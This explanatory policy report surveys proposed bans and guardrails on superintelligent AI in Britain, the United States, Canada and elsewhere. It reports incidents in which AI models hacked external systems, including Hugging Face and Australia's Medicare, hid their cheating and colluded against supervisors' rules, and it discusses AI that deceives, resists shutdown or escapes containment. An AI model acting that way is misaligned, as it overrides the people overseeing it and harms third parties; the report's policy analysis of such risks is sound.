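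| International aim | A G20 compact on human control | A worldwide ban |

Burnham's and Sobel's positions are closest on AI self-improvement. Sobel's bill would make automated AI research a crime unless people approved the methods before each important stage. Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, according to the Associated Press. A law based on that phrase might contain a rule much like Sobel's, and it would not need to mention superintelligence.

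Sobel's bill and Burnham's principle differ most over a superintelligence that people could control. The bill would ban it however safe it was, while the principle would allow it. Better safety research would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether anyone should have such a powerful system.

### Would any guardrail stop superintelligence?

Only the guardrail on control might amount to a prohibition. If developers had to prove that people could control a system before building it, they could not build superintelligence for now, because AISI has found no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques will be good enough. The effect would resemble the conditional prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's Statement.

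But Burnham has not said that developers would have to prove anything in advance. The promise that people can "tell when it is going wrong and step in" seems to describe a system that already exists. Stepping in may work when people can notice and correct a model's mistakes, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that could hide its intentions or resist shutdown.

The other guardrails would do even less to prevent superintelligence. A company could meet the openness requirement by telling governments that it was building superintelligence, describing the risks honestly and reporting every accident. Independent experts could find that it was managing those risks badly, but the plan gives nobody the power to halt the work as a result. The public benefit guardrail would not help either, because the leading developers already say they are building AI to advance science and medicine.

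A government could later turn the guardrails into a prohibition. It would need to decide how much evidence of control is enough, require developers to provide it before they start training a model, and give a regulator the power to refuse permission.

### Too weak, too late or too strict?

ControlAI had rejected plans milder than its own before Burnham announced his plan. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" development, Miotti objected to merely slowing it. His objection applies at least as strongly to the four guardrails, which do not limit the pace of development.

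However, the difference looks smaller under Miotti's own definition of superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems "which no human can control". Building such systems would break the principle that humans must always retain control. He could therefore argue that Burnham has accepted the case for a ban and only needs to enforce one.

Sobel told the Guardian, in remarks that Stan quotes, that he wants "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created". Burnham's plan does not provide one, but it partly meets the other request in the September letter from MPs and peers by using the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

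Some people in industry would go further than Burnham. Dario Amodei, who spoke to Burnham two days before the hearing, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that month, an essay on what an AI law should contain. According to IBTimes UK, his proposals include risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, which overlap with the guardrails, and measures to manage the pace of development, which are not among the guardrails. Amodei's company might benefit from rules that slow its rivals, but it is striking that a leading developer has asked for a restriction the prime minister has not proposed.

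Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because AI companies were unlikely to open themselves to scrutiny voluntarily. Such a condition would considerably strengthen the guardrail on openness, and Parliament could impose it without waiting for the G20, but it would regulate superintelligence rather than ban it.

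Robert Booth wrote in the Guardian that Burnham would try to make Britain a powerbroker, as Harold Macmillan had been between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so a compact without a prohibition would fall short of his example.

Trump, who opposes international guardrails, represents the view that even this plan is too strict. Ough criticised Burnham for taking too long, but also thought Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and by greatly expanding its data centres. If ministers took that advice, they would remove one of the two obstacles that Narayan had described as an effective ban.

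## The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Because most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are American, the ban would stop far more of the work than Alex Sobel's bill could in Britain. The Act would also pause work on large AI models of a kind companies have been building since 2023, and this pause would disrupt the industry much sooner than the ban itself. The bill has not left committee, and President Trump opposes restrictions like these.

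### Which date is right?

Some sources date the bill to 3 September 2026 and others to 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the earlier date, but Sanders announced the bill that day without introducing it. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

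Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, according to the sponsors' second press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the two had announced the bill earlier that month.

The bill has three main parts, which would start and end at different times.

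| Part | What it would do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Ban superintelligence | Never, unless Congress repealed it |
| Pause | Stop development of the most advanced AI | When a new department has its staff and rules |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | License developers, approve models and enforce the ban | Never, unless Congress abolished it |

### What the ban covers

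The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the release of 23 September, a system has to exceed human performance across most domains.

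The first version would have covered artificial general intelligence, which only matches human ability. It might also have covered models already on sale, because they can write software, translate and solve difficult mathematics problems, which a prosecutor could reasonably call a broad range of tasks.

Even the later definition covers less capable AI than the Future of Life Institute's Statement, which refers to AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The definition also doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field. On either reading, the bill would probably prohibit what Anthropic is openly trying to build, which Dario Amodei calls "powerful AI" and describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

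A system can also count as superintelligent if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This criterion is close to the British bill's definition and does not require comparing the system with human intelligence. A system that could design and release a lethal pandemic might qualify even if it had no other abilities.

The prohibition covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. An American company therefore could not avoid the ban by buying a superintelligence from abroad.

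### How much AI would the pause stop?

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 (ten million billion billion) or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) cites the bill's official section-by-section summary for this threshold.

That was a large amount of computing in 2023 but is ordinary for a leading model today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The pause would therefore cover a new model trained with half as much computing as GPT-4. Leading developers have greatly increased their computing power since then, so almost any new flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI would be over the threshold.

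The number of operations used to train most language models is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). In July 2024, Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone can download. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

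The threshold would still spare most universities and small companies. A company with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would take 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $14 million if the chips rent for $2 an hour each. A student who used an AI agent to improve a small medical model would stay far below the threshold, but the British draft could make that student a criminal.

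But computing power is an imperfect measure of capability. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although the model performed about as well as much more expensive American ones. A developer with efficient methods could therefore continue working during the pause. The permanent ban does not have this weakness, because it depends on what a system can do.

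The pause is on development, so people could presumably keep using models that companies have already released. Casar told reporters that the pause would not stop all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But companies often continue training a model after they release it, and they would want to know whether that counts as development.

### When would the pause end?

Stan reports that the halt would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That could easily take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies and their staff. An AI department would have to recruit most of its experts, many of them from the companies whose work the law had just stopped. Federal agencies usually take a year or more to write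 a major rule, and companies can then challenge it in court.

The president nominates the head of a department and oversees its rules, and so would have much influence over when the pause ends. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, while one who supported it could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty, since few government departments are ever "fully staffed". A fixed list of posts and rules would make the end of the pause harder to manipulate.

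### What the department would do

The department would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientists to advise it. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, in effect a licence, from the department. The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Officials would monitor models at every stage.

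The proposed act is much stricter than current US policy. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily share their models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. British ministers rejected a similar power in September, partly because so much AI runs abroad. That objection is much weaker in the United States, where the leading companies have their headquarters and many of their data centres.

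The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This might work if inspectors found one that a company had not yet switched on, but it would be unlikely to work on a system already capable of overthrowing the government. The bill therefore relies mainly on stopping developers earlier.

### The list of dangerous capabilities

The bill is also concerned with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that suggest a system is becoming too dangerous. The sponsors' release and Roll Call's report between them mention six:

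- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions
- subverting commands to shut down
- carrying out cyberattacks without authorisation
- developing new AI in place of human researchers

Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with one of these abilities. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems. Stan, referring to the official summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. In the sponsors' release, the department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could fix a model and keep it. (ExecutiveGov has the department eliminating "shutdown commands" themselves, which would defeat the purpose.)

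A complete ban would be very broad if officials took the list literally. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, so "deceiving people" could describe nearly every model on sale. It would make more sense to target models that deceive the people responsible for them, for example by hiding an ability during a safety test. The ban would also need a threshold for how much a model can help with weapons, because even a chemistry textbook provides some help.

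Casar said it was critical that the bill addressed "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He wants to halt this capability immediately. Andy Burnham later warned MPs about the same danger, but he wants an international principle of human control.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

People who violate the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide says the penalty applies to certain company decision-makers and individuals unaffiliated with a company who violate the law recklessly. Ordinary engineers therefore seem at less risk than under the British draft, which would make employees prove their innocence.

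The sponsors' release compares the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose because federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon. Sobel's bill, with a maximum of life imprisonment, is closer to that penalty.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently stops it from doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

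Dissolution is a more serious threat than a fine to a company that expects superintelligence to make it enormously rich, but it might be too drastic to use against the largest developers. Dissolving Google would shut down its search engine, its email service and data centres that thousands of other businesses rent, and any government would hesitate to do that over one research project. Seizing the models and withdrawing permission to develop AI would be more credible threats.

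### What about other countries?

The bill would make it US policy to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. The AI department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the government would coordinate with allies and use export controls. Export controls give the United States influence because American companies design most of the chips used to train advanced AI. Britain has nothing comparable to offer or withhold in the talks Sobel proposes.

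The ban and the pause would take effect in the United States even if no other country agreed to stop. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. They fear that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited.

The risk of pausing depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the pause. Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the country could pause briefly and stay ahead. A pause of several years would be riskier, and a permanent ban would eventually leave China free to build superintelligence alone unless it also agreed to stop. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

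Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, also wanted the two leaders to focus on AI safety. He asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would let both countries continue development.

### Who supports the bill

Sanders and Casar are the only members of Congress named in the launch release. Their bill has much less visible support than the British one, which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back.

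The sponsors attracted some supporters from inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reports. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

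These statements are evidence that some people who understand the technology are afraid of it, but they do not show that their employers would accept a ban. Scholz was also more cautious about a ban than the sponsors. He said it would be a good thing "for the foreseeable future", which is compatible with lifting it one day.

Sanders based much of his case on what companies had admitted. His office cited the Hugging Face attack, the three intrusions by Anthropic's models and a similar incident at Meta, where a model hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. According to Axios, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

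Sanders's office added that major AI companies had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise. Sanders told reporters that it was irresponsible to let the companies make more advanced products if their own leaders admitted they were losing control. This is a good argument for compulsory limits, but it supports the pause more strongly than a permanent ban. The July incidents involved current models and careless testing, and better rules might prevent similar ones.

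### Why others oppose it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded to the bill on the day Sanders announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

Castro made this criticism before the sponsors released the full text. His concern about lost benefits is reasonable for the pause, which would delay general-purpose models that could help scientists and businesses. It is less convincing against the ban, because researchers could still use AI for medicine without building a system better than people at most things. To show that the ban itself would prevent too much good, he would need to argue that some important benefits require superintelligence and that people could control it well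 enough to obtain them.

The Alliance for Secure AI also declined to support the bill, even though it wants action on superintelligence. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" for taking the danger seriously but that Congress needed "a more measured approach". Earlier in September he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi to end reckless competition.

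### Trump's speech to the United Nations

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced the bill. He again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said he would not stifle something he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said.

Trump probably used "super intelligence" to mean something other than what Sanders wants to ban, although the remark sounds like a direct endorsement of it. In the same speech he announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Common Dreams concluded that he did not know the term already had a specific meaning. The speech is therefore weak evidence that he wants machines to surpass people or escape their control.

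Trump described AI as a race that the United States was winning and intended to keep winning. This suggests that he would oppose the bill, because its pause would stop the country's leading AI companies until the new department was ready. His government prefers voluntary measures, including an accord that AI companies signed at the White House a week after his remarks, although it has also agreed to a dialogue with China. ExecutiveGov reports that Trump planned to create an AI Force and appoint an official to lead federal AI policy, neither of which requires a limit on development.

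The name change could also make the argument for prohibition harder to explain. If official documents use "super intelligence" to mean all AI, voters may think a ban on superintelligence would also ban chatbots and hospital software. Casar used the confusion to his advantage, replying that superintelligence could kill "countless numbers of people" but that Trump "says he wants to encourage it".

### Milder proposals in Congress

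Not all Republicans share Trump's view. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) a year before the Sanders bill. Their bill concerns superintelligence but would not ban it.

The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme for advanced AI within 90 days. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and develop ways to contain dangerous systems. It would also help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence, loss of human oversight and threats to human existence, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Companies that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

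*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the bill despite "a handful of small issues". According to the analysis, the bill would create an institution the government could build on and give officials a better understanding of how AI was changing. This is the main attraction of the milder approach for people who fear extinction, because a government that cannot tell how capable a model is would struggle to enforce a ban.

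| | Sanders and Casar | Hawley and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations that bring a model under the rules | 10^25 or more | More than 10^26 |
| Superintelligence | Banned permanently | Studied as a risk |
| Other advanced AI | Paused, then allowed with a charter and approval | Allowed, with disclosure and testing before release |
| Responsible body | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Programme within the Department of Energy |
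| Heaviest penalty | 20 years in prison, or dissolution for a company | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Duration | Permanent ban, temporary pause | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The higher threshold that LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives for the Hawley bill would exclude GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. A bigger limitation is that the bill's main condition applies when a company releases a model, so a developer could train a superintelligence and run it privately without meeting that condition. Campaigners fear that a superintelligence might escape at that stage. The Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system within 360 days and update it every year, so lawmakers could close this gap later, though the bill would not require them to.

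In March 2026 Sanders had tried a less direct approach, introducing the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would limit the growth of computing power without defining superintelligence. Axios reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also opposes data centres, so an alliance between the left and the populist right is possible, though the superintelligence ban has not yet produced one in Congress.

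Congress has been slow to pass even modest AI laws. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, citing incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments.

### What happens in January 2027

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. If Sanders reintroduces it as planned, it will receive a new number and restart the legislative process, and any supporters will have to sign on again. He and Casar could then correct the text, for example by defining when the department counts as fully staffed.

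The new Congress should be more receptive to the bill, with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority if his party won them, and Representative Yassamin Ansari made a similar appeal after the election. The party's leaders could now arrange hearings and a House vote, but they have not promised either.

Democrats are also divided on how far to go. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish AI proposals in September, and the Los Angeles Times describes Maryland Governor Wes Moore's proposal as a plan to regulate AI. If the nominee also prefers regulation, the ban could remain a demand of the party's left.

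Even a united party could not pass the bill alone, because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The bill therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind or many Republicans oppose him.

Part of the act might pass sooner. Congress often adds smaller measures to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto, and in January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of one. A new department and a ban on superintelligence are probably too much to pass this way, but compulsory testing or a rule against AI that resists shutdown might win enough Republican votes.

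## Canada and other legislatures

More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators have asked their government to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligence. Ministers have neither agreed nor refused, and have focused on chatbots, privacy and research into safer AI. Elsewhere, few legislators have put their names to anything that mentions superintelligence. California's legislature once endorsed principles that allow people to build it.

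### What the Canadian lawmakers signed

ControlAI launched its Canadian campaign around the start of June 2026. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, the launch came days before the national AI strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney released on 4 June.

The signatories describe superintelligent AI as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Alex Sobel had used nearly the same words in his shutdown amendment at Westminster in March. This description, like the definition on ControlAI's home page, makes danger part of what superintelligence means.

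They also say that Nobel Prize winners, leading scientists and company heads have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This slightly exaggerates the 2023 statement. Its signatories wanted governments to treat extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not say that the risks were equally large.

The statement ends with a request that Canada negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Ronald Reagan made the phrase famous in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. ControlAI doesn't specify what inspectors would look at, though data centres and stocks of AI chips are the obvious candidates.

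A Canadian signature is much better evidence of support for a ban than a British one, because British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement asked only for binding regulation. Canadian signatories agree that protecting Canadians from superintelligence "at home and abroad" must be a national security priority, but their only concrete request is for talks. They don't ask for a domestic law, so an MP could sign the Canadian text and still oppose a Canadian version of Sobel's bill.

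### Who signed

ControlAI listed 13 names on 3 June. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that favours independence for Quebec. The Bloc elected 22 MPs in April 2025, but one of those, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now sits as an independent and signed separately. Counting the other 21 individually brings the total to 33, which is presumably the source of the figure "more than 30". AI Governance Tracker lists three more senators, which would make 36.

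| Party | MPs elected in April 2025 | MPs behind the statement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 169 | 3 |
| Conservative | 144 | 4 |
| Bloc Québécois | 22 | 22, including Savard-Tremblay |
| New Democratic | 7 | 0 |
| Green | 1 | 0 |

The campaign is cross-party, but well over half of its supporters joined through one party's collective decision, and only nine MPs signed by name. A signature for a whole caucus commits the party more firmly than a few individual signatures would, but it is weaker evidence of what each MP thinks.

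All three Liberals are former cabinet ministers. Judy Sgro was immigration minister under Paul Martin, Jonathan Wilkinson held the environment and natural resources posts, and Steven Guilbeault was environment minister before he resigned from Carney's cabinet in November 2025 over a pipeline agreement. Guilbeault, a former Greenpeace campaigner, has little else in common with Conservative signatories such as Arnold Viersen and Cathay Wagantall, who are best known as social conservatives. Most of the seven senators, who include Colin Deacon, Kim Pate and Tony Loffreda, belong to no party.

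ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, a former AI safety scientist at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, leads the work and briefed 34 of them in February 2026 alone. Even if every supporter attended a briefing, at most 30% of those briefed signed, compared with almost half in Britain. The stronger demand may have discouraged some people. Many may also have been undecided, because these lists date from the first days of the campaign.

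### The hearings

On 1 December 2025, six months before the statement reached Parliament, ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, made three recommendations to a Commons committee, according to the House of Commons transcript. He said Canada should publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause extinction, begin negotiating an international prohibition, and bar anyone from developing it in Canada. Five weeks later, Lord Fairfax made the same three requests of the British government.

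The Commons ethics committee had already begun studying AI and its regulation, and it heard from several people who shared Leahy's concerns. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, testified on 2 February (House of Commons, *Evidence, Number 025*, 2026). A week earlier, another witness said that Carney had just put Canada in a leadership role and urged it to push for global safety measures and hold public hearings across the country, according to that day's House of Commons transcript.

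In ControlAI's impact report, Andrea Miotti says that the group's work "led to" the hearings (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI's staff testified to two Commons committees and two Senate committees. But the ethics committee's study covered AI in general, so the group may have had more influence over which witnesses MPs heard than over whether they held hearings.

Senators heard the argument in April, when Leahy appeared before their transport and communications committee alongside Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who said that Canada needed to update its laws to address AI, according to the Senate of Canada. The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) reports that a witness told a Senate committee that Ottawa must ban superintelligence to protect democracy as well as to prevent extinction. The argument about democracy would apply even if a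 superintelligence obeyed its owners, since they might gain enormous power over everyone else.

The Canadian House of Commons industry committee finished its hearings on 16 June. Nello Giuliani, a student volunteer with Mines Action Canada, wrote that it would report in the autumn and that the topics it discussed included defence, autonomous weapons and public trust. The Senate has given its social affairs committee until 31 December 2026 to report on AI's risks and benefits. A search found no Canadian bill or motion to prohibit superintelligence.

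### "I almost need a one-word answer"

Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, appeared before the ethics committee on 5 February. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 026* (2026), Luc Thériault, a Bloc MP, welcomed him by remarking that the committee had asked ten times.

Thériault asked what Solomon would do to manage superintelligence. Solomon replied that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were concerned but that Rich Sutton, another prominent Canadian AI researcher, had "a slightly different view", so there was little consensus. Thériault objected that more than 350 people had signed a warning. He said experts disagreed only about whether humanity was playing Russian roulette with one, two or three bullets.

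Solomon was right that experts disagree. A few hundred signatures show that many serious people are worried, but not how many are unworried, since those people don't sign warnings. Still, governments often have to act before experts agree, and the disagreement did not prevent him from saying what Canada would do if Hinton and Bengio were right.

When Thériault asked about preparing for cyberattacks by autonomous AI, Solomon pointed to a cybersecurity bill and then to Canada's investment in quantum computing, a different technology. Finally, Thériault asked whether he would recommend a pause and work with other countries to avoid being overtaken in a race to superintelligence. The chair, who was running out of time, said he almost needed a one-word answer. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Solomon said that Canada had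 invested $50 million in its AI Safety Institute and that safety was "top of mind", but he did not answer yes or no.

British ministers had answered peers in much the same way in January, by describing their safety institute. Solomon said at the same hearing that his job was to be neither a cheerleader nor a doomsayer. That attitude is reasonable, but a government could hold it whether it supported or opposed a ban.

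### What the government did instead

In *AI for All*, his strategy of 4 June, Carney promises more than $2 billion in funding and aims to create 250,000 jobs by 2031, according to a summary by IRRG (2026), a research group at Carleton University. Protecting Canadians is one of the strategy's six pillars, alongside skills, adoption, infrastructure, Canadian companies and trusted partners. The government had already committed $240 million to help Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, build a data centre, so it has a direct interest in the industry's growth.

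Ministers have been more willing to legislate against harm from existing products. Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have procedures for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* reports that the bill's new regulator would take 18 months to set up. Solomon told senators in April that Canada would "not rely simply on self-regulation", according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was discussing OpenAI. After the tragedy in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, he had summoned the company to Ottawa over how it decides when to alert the police.

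These laws respond to past deaths, and people can support them without believing in superintelligence, but they would do very little to prevent it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction. Solomon responded that there were regulatory and technical solutions, and pointed to his planned privacy law and its new regulator, according to CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). A privacy regulator could punish a company for misusing personal data, which is a different danger from the one Coxon described.

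A week later, someone asked Solomon whether AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) notes that he did not answer directly. It also reports that he announced up to $300 million that day from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to design a new kind of AI that is trustworthy from the start. This is Canada's most substantial response to the fear of losing control of AI. Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, which the government has not adopted.

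Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, was on the same panel. He objected to putting a number such as 10% on the risk of extinction, which he called a "gut vibe check". He has a point, because nobody can calculate that probability from past cases, but the same uncertainty makes it impossible to show that the risk is negligible. He also objected that a few Silicon Valley companies might write rules that kept out their competitors. An outright ban would be less prone to this problem than a licensing system, because it would stop the largest companies too.

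### Carney's technology stability board

Carney wants an international body for AI modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board monitors the financial system and makes non-binding recommendations. Solomon told reporters on 22 September that the AI body, which did not yet exist, would evaluate models before release to check that they were "aligned" with their purpose, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

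Tests before release, like the shutdown amendment at Westminster, would miss a system that escaped during development. But shared tests could make a prohibition easier to enforce later.

Carney also joined other national leaders in a statement at the UN that day. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, counts 20 countries, including Germany, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey. They proposed to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

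This is the closest the Canadian government has come to ControlAI's request. It covers much of the "verify" part but does not include a prohibition. The leaders agreed only to explore having states meet once a developer crossed a threshold, and they did not commit to stopping the work. When a reporter asked Solomon the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts, he talked about chatbot regulation and the funding for Bengio.

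### Germany and the European Union

ControlAI's German campaign has won much less support. Miotti wrote in his impact report that the group had greatly increased its briefings in Canada and Germany in early 2026, but on 27 April the German statement had one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. His signature is weak evidence of any demand on the German government, because his text still contained the misplaced request to Canada and ControlAI's page invited members of the House of Lords to join him. A search found no motion or bill in the Bundestag calling for a ban.

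In February 2017, long before ControlAI existed, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to adopt a resolution on robotics drafted by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. In an introductory paragraph, the Parliament accepted that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Delvaux's 2016 draft had also warned that this might threaten humanity's ability to control its creation and even humanity's survival, but the Parliament left that warning out. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose rules on liability and ethics for robots but did not call for a ban.

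The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't mention superintelligence either, although its preamble lists loss of control and models that copy themselves among possible risks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, almost exactly the point at which Bernie Sanders's bill would halt development. The Act instead lets the developer continue, but requires it to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

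The Act also forbids a short list of practices, which does not include building superintelligence. A search of other EU parliaments found no proposal to add it to the list.

### The US states, Australia and elsewhere

In 2018, California's legislature adopted a resolution endorsing the 23 Asilomar AI Principles as a guide for policy. The last of these is that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. The resolution, sponsored by Kevin Kiley, a Republican, did not call for a ban and has no legal force.

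The Future of Life Institute organised the 2017 conference that produced those principles, which set conditions on how people should build superintelligence. In 2025 it called for a prohibition. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since the 2025 Statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied. A search for state bills that would ban superintelligence found none, though state legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year and the search could easily have missed one.

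An OpenAI agent broke into systems belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "obviously unacceptable", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Australia also has an inquiry into the OpenAI breaches, but investigators can establish how an agent got in, and who should pay for the damage, without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence. In December 2025, before the breach, the government had dropped plans for compulsory guardrails on high-risk AI and chosen to rely mainly on existing laws and a new safety institute. A search found no Australian bill or motion to prohibit superintelligence.

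Searches for New Zealand, Japan, India and Brazil also found nothing, although they could have missed texts in local languages. Japan passed a general law on AI in 2025 that mainly promotes research and use, and Brazil's Senate approved a stricter bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses of AI. ControlAI concentrates on Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, so perhaps no one has asked legislators in the other countries for a signature.

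### Has any government endorsed a prohibition?

As of late September 2026, no national government appears to have publicly endorsed a ban on superintelligence. Britain has rejected one, the United States opposes even milder international controls, and Canada has avoided the question.

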